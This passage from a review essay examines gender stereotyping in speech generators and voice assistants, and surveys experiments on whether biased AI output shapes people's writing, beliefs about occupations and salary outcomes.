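Liu and colleagues also tested whether a female-typed subject made a model's own voice sound more feminine when it read the passage back. They found no reliable change, but all five models spoke in a voice fixed in advance, and three could not change it at all. To learn whether systems associate voices with occupations, researchers need systems that choose their own voice.

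Bark, a speech generator from Suno, chooses a voice when the user does not specify a speaker. In *Who Gets the Mic?*, Puhach, Payberah and Székely (2025) gave it first-person sentences covering 26 occupations, such as "I work as a developer". They generated each sentence ten times and repeated the whole test.

Bark used both female and male voices for 73 per cent of the occupations. For 15 per cent it consistently chose the stereotyped voice, which was male for mechanics and female for hairdressers, librarians and teachers. For the remaining 12 per cent it went against the stereotype by giving female voices to chief executives, cooks and analysts. It gave female voices to female-typed and male-typed occupations equally often, about 60 per cent of the time.

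Even the consistent results may be mostly due to chance. Puhach and colleagues counted a preference when at least seven of ten voices were the same gender in both rounds. If Bark produced a female voice 60 per cent of the time regardless of occupation, about four of the 26 occupations would meet that standard by chance. Six did, and three were male-typed. Only the preference for a male voice for the mechanic is hard to explain this way.

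Bark had learned which words are associated with women, but this hardly affected the voices it chose for different jobs. When a sentence included a name such as David or Anna, the voice usually matched the name's gender. Bark also used a female voice more often when speakers described themselves with words associated with women (65 per cent) than with words associated with men (50 per cent). Words that consistently received a female voice included "housewife", "fussy" and "prissy".

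Parler-TTS, a family of speech generators that take a written description of how to speak, gave very different results. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, Kuan and Lee (2025) had four versions read neutral sentences with instructions such as "act like a nurse", covering 109 occupations. They compared the share of female voices in 500 recordings for each occupation with the share when the instruction was neutral or missing. This baseline is needed because the generators favoured one gender even when instructed to act like a person.

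Compared with neutral instructions, carpenters, mechanics and plumbers received more male voices, while nurses, nannies and receptionists received more female voices. Two of the strongest effects were for "fisherman" and "midwife", where part of the word suggests a gender, but that cannot explain the results for carpenters or nannies.

The pattern seems to reflect who does each job more than the traits the job is thought to require. "Manager" also leaned male, but in the largest model the effect was less than half as strong as for "barber", even though most people would probably say that managing takes more agency than cutting hair. This is only an impression, because Kuan and Lee did not collect ratings of the occupations. Collecting them for all 109 occupations would make a good test.

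Adding a sentence to correct the bias had mixed results. Asking the generator to pay attention to diversity helped in two of the models but often made female-typed occupations more female in a third. A reminder that the occupation "can be male or female" frequently turned a male bias into a female one. A user who wants a particular voice would do better to ask for it directly than to rely on these sentences.

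The contrast between Bark and Parler-TTS may come from the task as much as the software. Someone who says "I work as a mechanic" gives one fact about themselves, while an instruction to act like a mechanic invites an impression of a typical one. Nobody has yet tried both kinds of prompt on the same system.

### Do listeners want the voice to fit the task?

When a system speaks, listeners may apply stereotypes to it. Role congruity theory applies directly here because the listeners are human. It predicts that people will prefer a female voice for tasks that seem to need warmth and a male voice for tasks that seem to need authority. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* describes early findings that people apply gender stereotypes to computers, though the evidence on whether their voice preferences depend on the task is mixed.

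*Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) recounts an experiment in which people trusted a female voice more for home automation and a male voice more for office automation. The theory predicts this kind of reversal, and a general preference for female voices could not produce it. But controlling automated devices takes little warmth or dominance in either place, so listeners may simply have associated women with homes and men with offices, based on who they think is usually there.

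Other research described in the same paper found that the task did not affect how people perceived the assistant. One study found instead that women were more sceptical than men of voice assistants, whichever voice they heard.

The quality of a voice can matter as much as its gender. *Identifying synthetic voices qualities for conversational agents* (2022) reports how suitable people thought various synthetic voices were for housework, which the theory predicts they would associate with women. In one comparison among older listeners, a low-quality male voice seemed less suitable than a low-quality female one, but a high-quality male voice did not have this disadvantage. Older people also thought both male and female voices were more suitable for housework than younger people did.

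If an experiment uses one good female voice and one poor male voice, researchers could mistake a difference in sound quality for a stereotype. A valid test would use several voices of each gender, match them for quality, and have each one perform both a caring task and a commanding one. The theory predicts that female voices will have a larger advantage in the caring task, even if listeners prefer them for both.

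### The criticism of female assistants

The best-known objection to gendered voices is a report from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. West, Kraut and Chew (2019) called it *I'd Blush If I Could*, after the reply that Apple's assistant Siri used to give when a user called it a sexist name. By April 2019 Apple had changed the reply to "I don't know how to respond to that", but West, Kraut and Chew objected that Siri was still submissive.

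Much of the argument resembles social role theory. People who hear a female voice take orders all day are, in effect, seeing another woman in a subordinate job. According to SBS's *'Hardwired subservience'*, the report warned that the spread of female assistants greatly increases how often people associate "woman" with "assistant". Saniye Gülser Corat, then UNESCO's director for gender equality, added a prescriptive point. She says in UN News' *Are robots sexist?* that the assistants' "hardwired subservience" affects how users talk to female voices and sets an example of how women should behave when asked for something.

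UNESCO attributed the design partly to the shortage of women in the teams that build these products. Role congruity theory also suggests that any team, whatever its mix of men and women, might have expected customers to prefer a female voice, because an assistant should be helpful, patient and undemanding, and those traits fit the stereotype of women better than that of men.

The report recommended that companies stop making assistants female by default and program them to discourage sexist abuse. According to Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices*, the report also recommended that companies explore a neutral "machine gender".

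Apple acted on the advice about defaults. Siri had defaulted to a female voice in 17 of 21 languages, including American English. *Alexa, Google, Siri* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2021) reports that Apple announced in March 2021 that users would choose a voice when they set up the assistant. At that time, Amazon's Alexa had only a female voice, and Google Assistant defaulted to a female voice but also offered a male one. When asked, all three assistants said they had no gender.

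Users often called the assistants "she" despite the denials. Abercrombie and colleagues collected about 39,000 reviews and forum posts and counted the pronouns people used for each assistant. "She" or "her" made up 81 per cent of the pronouns for Siri and between 70 and 77 per cent of those for Alexa. For Google Assistant the figure was 37 per cent in app reviews and 11 per cent on Reddit, where most people wrote "it". Google Assistant also had a female voice by default, so its impersonal name may explain the difference. But the products and their users differ in other ways, and an experiment that changed only the name would be more convincing.

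A neutral voice may not work as UNESCO hoped. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) reports that listeners often heard voices designed to be genderless, such as Q, as male or female. It also describes research in which ambiguous voices did not reduce people's trust. The review mentions a simpler proposal, which is for the assistant to pick a voice at random or switch between voices. This would weaken the link between women and assistants without requiring a voice that everyone hears as neutral.

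## What harm do stereotyped outputs do?

UNESCO's criticism of female voice assistants assumed that people who hear a woman's voice taking orders come to expect women to take orders. Most audits cannot test such an assumption because they examine only the output, and a stereotyped output does not necessarily harm anyone.

### Two kinds of harm

Researchers usually distinguish allocational from representational harm. Allocational harm occurs when a system unfairly denies people an opportunity or resource, such as a job, a loan or a service. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a demeaning or limiting way, or fails to recognise that the group exists.

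The distinction dates from 2017, when Solon Barocas and colleagues wrote about it and Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, explained it in a conference speech, "The Trouble with Bias". According to Gizmodo, Crawford's hypothetical example of an allocational harm was a bank whose software keeps refusing mortgages to women. She also described how one kind of harm can lead to the other. Latanya Sweeney had found that searching for names common among Black Americans brought up adverts for criminal background checks. An employer who searched for an applicant's name might see such an advert and reject the applicant. Crawford argued that linking Black people with crime was wrong even if no employer ever saw the advert.

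*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (2022) later reviewed 172 papers and added three categories to the list: harm to relationships between people, harm to society, and poor quality of service. For example, a voice system that understood women less well than men would give women poor service.

*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in systems that process written language. It found that many did not explain who the bias harms, or how. About a third gave no apparent ethical reason for studying bias, and often worried only about the system's performance. Thirty papers gave allocational harm as a motivation, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Some measured stereotypes but justified the work by speculating about effects on résumé screening. Blodgett and colleagues recommend treating representational harm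 as wrong in itself, so that researchers can justify studying it without claiming that it also leads to outcomes such as lost jobs.

The problem persists. *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias* (2025) reports that only 45 per cent of the papers it reviewed gave clear ethical reasoning for their choices.

The biases found in the audits described earlier would harm different groups. Most models slightly favoured women when screening résumés, so an employer who relied on them would mostly harm men. The gaps in salary advice would harm women. A single score for "gender bias" would combine these harms.

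### From an output to an outcome

When a model makes the decision itself, as in automated résumé screening, a biased output can cost someone a job directly. In most other uses, four things have to happen before anyone loses money or an opportunity:

1. Exposure: a person encounters a stereotyped output.
2. Uptake: the person uses it, for example by copying a sentence or adopting a salary target.
3. Changed belief or choice: the person thinks or acts differently as a result.
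4. Changed outcome: somebody ends up with lower pay, a different job or a worse service.

The effect of stereotyped advice can shrink at each step between the advice and a person's pay. In one study, Born and colleagues found that models advised women to ask for $2,408 less than men on average. If half of women followed the advice, and each dollar less they asked for lowered their pay by 50 cents, women would lose an average of about $600 in the first year.

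Hossain and colleagues cite a British survey in which the share of students using AI rose from 66 per cent in 2024 to 92 per cent in 2025. Exposure to stereotyped output is harder to estimate than AI use because, as the audits show, the amount of stereotyping depends heavily on the model and the task.

Stereotyped outputs can deny people the chance to apply for a job by keeping them from hearing about it. *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms* (Vlasceanu and Amodio, 2022) cites research finding that Facebook's job advert algorithm disproportionately suggested jobs such as nurse or secretary to women, and janitor or taxi driver to men. This evidence comes from a real advertising system, but not from a language model.

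*Large Language Models are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* (2024) discusses whether anyone has shown that bias in language models does harm, or only that it could. It notes that even a prominent study of dialect prejudice asked models for hypothetical decisions, but argues that in most fields potential harm would be enough to justify much more caution. This is a fair argument for caution, but it doesn't show how large the harm is.

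### Does a model's bias get into people's writing?

In June 2026, Hossain and colleagues tested whether people take up a model's stereotypes by asking 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional student. Participants worked from short biographies, which came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Some participants wrote without AI, while others had to consult Llama 3.3 at least three times. The researchers instructed one version of the model to consider only the person's experience and skills, and another to steer women and men towards stereotyped jobs without admitting it.

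A classifier then labelled each sentence in the essays as agentic or communal. The table gives the average share of agentic sentences and the percentage of essays that recommended a job stereotyped for the person's gender.

| Help with writing | Agentic, essays about men | Agentic, essays about women | Gap | Stereotyped job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.750 | 0.632 | 0.117 | 45% |
| Neutral model | 0.676 | 0.644 | 0.032 | 39% |
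| Biased model | 0.723 | 0.481 | 0.242 | 71% |

The gap between essays about men and women was 1.51 standard deviations with the biased model and 0.66 without AI. Almost all of the change was in the essays about women. Students recommended a female-typed job in 70 per cent of those essays when they used the biased model and in 15 per cent when they used the neutral one. None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported noticing anything unusual in its suggestions. Role congruity theory predicts that an employer who read such a description of a woman would see her as less suited to a leadership post.

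This is good evidence that a strong bias can pass into people's writing, but few users are likely to encounter one this strong. When the models wrote essays by themselves, the gap between men and women was 0.343 for the biased model and 0.019 for the neutral one, which could be chance. Ordinary use of the same model for this task might therefore pass on very little bias. An earlier German study of students' writing, which Hossain and colleagues set out to improve on, found no transfer, probably because its assistant showed no measurable bias.

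Hossain and colleagues also suggest that a neutral model may reduce people's own stereotyping, but their evidence is weak. The gap was smaller than without AI mainly because students described men as less agentic, and the difference in job recommendations could easily be due to chance. The measure of stereotyped jobs can also be misleading, because if every student had recommended engineering to everyone, half of the essays would count as stereotyped even though women and men had received the same advice. Students who used the neutral model did give women and men similar advice, recommending male-typed jobs to 62 per cent of the men and 60 per cent of the women.

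Removing a model's bias may not be enough to keep stereotypes out of what people write with it. Hossain and colleagues describe an experiment by Connor Baumler and Hal Daumé in which people's stories remained stereotyped even when the predictive text suggested words that went against the stereotypes.

### Does it change what people think?

A student can accept a suggested sentence about a fictional woman without changing her own views about women. Experiments on AI writing assistants have measured users' opinions as well as the text they wrote, but those opinions were not about gender.

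In *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people on social and political questions and gave some of them autocomplete suggestions deliberately biased towards one side. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that participants' attitudes moved towards the suggested position and that they tended not to notice. Warning them about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the shift.

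The suggestions also influenced people more than ready-made arguments did. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports the researchers' explanation that people persuade themselves by writing the opinion down. That explanation can't be complete, because attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text.

An earlier experiment by members of the same team gives a rough idea of how large the effect on writing is. In Waldron (2023), *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, more than 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Those with a biased AI assistant were twice as likely as those without AI to write a paragraph that agreed with the assistant, and significantly more likely to say they held the same view.

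These experiments make it more plausible that stereotyped suggestions could change beliefs about women and men, but they don't establish it, because some participants may never have thought much about standardised testing, whereas everyone has spent a lifetime observing women and men.

People may also trust AI more than they trust each other. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad. They changed their answer 33 per cent of the time when an AI disagreed with them, but only 11 per cent of the time when another person did. When the other person's answers were labelled "AI", the figure was 32 per cent, so the label seems to have had a large effect.

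People may be more resistant to advice about their own lives. *Tailored to you* (2026) followed people through several sessions with a chatbot. At the first session, people using either of two personalised versions took up its advice less than those using an ordinary one, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. Uptake then rose in every group, and one of the personalised groups caught up. The study was not about gender, but advice that changes with a user's gender is also personalised. People may be wary of it at first and less so once they are used to the system.

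### Pictures and beliefs about jobs

The best experiments on gender and belief use pictures. Vlasceanu and Amodio chose four occupations that most Americans don't know: chandler, draper, peruker and lapidary. They showed 130 people image search results for each one, in which either 90 per cent or half of the people were men. Participants who saw the balanced images said a woman was more likely than a man to do the job in 58 per cent of their answers, compared with 31 per cent for those who saw mostly men. The balanced group was also about 25 percentage points more likely to choose the woman when picking between a female and a male applicant.

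The balanced images accounted for most of the effect. Participants expected these workers to be men before they saw any pictures, and the male-dominated images did not significantly strengthen that expectation. But in a second experiment with 137 people, mostly male images did make people expect men more, and mostly female images made them expect women. Both experiments gave participants almost no other information. Someone who has never heard of a peruker (a wigmaker) can reasonably conclude from a page of male perukers that most of them are men. A page of male nurses would probably do less to change anyone's idea of a nurse.

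Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, used more familiar occupations and found a smaller effect. They asked 423 Americans to look up 22 occupations each, using either Google Images or Google News, or to look up unrelated things such as apples. Participants then rated how strongly they associated each occupation with women or men. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (entirely one gender), the average rating was 0.06 higher after searching for images of occupations than after either of the other tasks, and reading news text made no difference.

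That last result matters for language models, which mostly produce text. News articles often describe an occupation without giving anyone's gender, while a photograph of a person nearly always suggests one. A model's story about a nurse called Sarah is more like the photograph, because her name suggests a gender. But even participants who found text that indicated a gender reported weaker associations than those who found gendered images.

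On average, image search results exaggerate the real gender imbalance in occupations only modestly. Guilbeault and colleagues compared Google Images results for 685 occupations with American labour statistics. Their averages correspond to about 54 per cent men in the statistics and 57.5 per cent in the images. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study in which search images shifted people's estimates of an occupation's gender mix by about 7 per cent.

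Glickman and Sharot asked Stable Diffusion, a widely used AI image generator, for pictures of financial managers, and 85 per cent of the results showed White men. Participants repeatedly chose which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager, both before and after seeing these pictures. The share of choices that went to the White man rose from 32 to 38 per cent. People who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such rise.

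Across all three racial groups shown, the share of people choosing a woman fell from about 46 to 42 per cent. Most of that fall came from fewer people choosing an Asian woman, while the share choosing a White woman barely changed. The experiment is therefore evidence that generated images can change people's judgements, but it does not isolate the effect of gender.

*Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (2024) reports that errors reinforcing a stereotype had little immediate effect on people's beliefs, attitudes or behaviour. But people found these errors upsetting, women more so than men. Measuring only changes in belief would have made the errors look almost harmless. This supports Blodgett and colleagues' view that representational harm should count even when it leads to no further harm.

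### The feedback loop

Social role theory suggests that small effects could build up, because AI output adds to the roles in which people see women and men. If the output exaggerates the division of labour, stereotypes should become stronger. People may then act on those stereotypes when they hire, choose a career, or write the text that the next models learn from.

Researchers have measured some parts of this loop and not others.

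| Part of the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Unequal societies lead to unequal output | In two sets of countries (37 and 52), image searches for "person" returned more men where gender inequality was greater |
| Output changes beliefs about who does a job | Experiments found changes, mostly measured straight afterwards |
| Those beliefs change choices | Participants chose between invented applicants |
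| Choices change who holds which roles | None of these studies measured this |
| A model learns from biased human judgements and passes the bias on | Shown for judgements of faces, not of gender |

Vlasceanu and Amodio's comparison of countries is correlational, so something else about those countries could explain it. The table also leaves out the most distinctive step in social role theory, the inference from roles to traits. Participants in these experiments said who was likely to do a job, but did not rate how communal or agentic women and men are. Koenig and Eagly found that expected traits follow expected roles, but they told people about the roles directly. A researcher could repeat their experiment with a week of AI-written stories in place of the demographers' forecast.

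The face experiment by Glickman and Sharot comes closest to a complete feedback loop. Fifty people called 53 per cent of the sets of faces "more sad", although the correct figure was 50. An image classifier trained on their answers gave that response 65 per cent of the time. New participants started at about 50 per cent but reached 61 per cent after working with the classifier. When people learned from other people instead, the bias did not grow.

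The classifier exaggerated because the human answers were inconsistent. When Glickman and Sharot trained it on random answers, 53 per cent of which were "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. Because the faces didn't help predict those answers, the classifier could be right most often by always giving the more common one. A language model given only the fact that someone is a nurse is in a similar position, which may help to explain why some models wrote "she" so much more often than "he".

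Whether a loop of this kind gets out of control depends on what else people see. Suppose that women hold 20 per cent of engineering jobs, which is 30 points below half. Suppose also that a model exaggerates people's beliefs, so that the gap from half is 1.2 times as large in its output as in their minds. If people average what they see in real life with what they see in the output, then:

new gap in belief = (1 − w) × 30 + w × 1.2 × old gap in belief

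Here w is the weight people give to the output. If w is 0.3, the gap settles at about 33 points, and people believe that 17 per cent of engineers are women. If w is 0.6, it settles at about 43 points, and they believe that 7 per cent are. These numbers are invented, and none of the studies estimated w. The calculation also keeps the real share of women fixed, although discouraged women might leave engineering and make the gap larger. But it shows why an exaggeration that is trivial for someone who works with engineers could be serious for a child who has never met one.

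The loop can also weaken stereotypes. Mostly female images led Vlasceanu and Amodio's participants to favour women, and accurate algorithms improved the judgement of Glickman and Sharot's participants. These two remedies can conflict. If 10 per cent of workers in an occupation are women, balanced pictures may encourage girls to join, but they misinform anyone who wants to know how many women work in it now. In her 2017 speech, Crawford asked whose idea of neutrality such corrections should follow, a question that researchers cannot answer by experiment.

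### What if the difference is useful?

Different advice may suit some of the people who receive it, such as women who want flexible hours. Others could ignore it, but they may not recognize it as stereotyped because they see only their own conversations. Born and colleagues point out that an employer can compare what it offers women and men, but a candidate cannot see what the model would have told a man in her position. People are also poor judges of how much a system has influenced them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, although the two had influenced them equally.

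Hiding the user's gender would prevent a model from using it, but it would also make some answers less useful. *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) reports that ChatGPT gave richer, less generic answers when a prompt mentioned gender. Some of the added detail was stereotyped, associating men with careers and assertiveness, and women with growth and emotions. The extra detail can be valuable in medicine, as when GPT-4 added the effect of menopause to leaflets on heart disease. Whether to hide gender should therefore depend on the question, because explaining some health risks requires the patient's sex, but suggesting a salary does not require the applicant's gender.

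### The long run

There is very little evidence on long-term outcomes. Three days after the search task, Guilbeault and colleagues retested how quickly people paired men with science and women with the liberal arts. Only those who had searched for images still showed a stronger bias than the control group. The researchers call this result suggestive because scores on that test were less stable across their studies than people's stated beliefs. Glickman and Sharot say nobody yet knows how long the bias in their experiments lasts.

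Born and colleagues did not study how users respond to career advice. They cite decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain, so the advice could plausibly affect pay. They also note that the loss from a lower starting salary can compound, because employers often give raises as a percentage of current pay.

If a woman started on $2,408 less than a man and both received annual raises of 3 per cent, she would earn about $115,000 less over 30 years. With the earlier assumptions about how many women follow the advice and how much employers concede, the average loss would be about $29,000. Both calculations leave out anything that might close the gap, such as a change of job or a pay review. Choukhmane and colleagues' estimate of lower retirement savings for women also comes from a simulation. To measure the real loss, researchers would have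 to randomly assign people different advice and track their pay for years.
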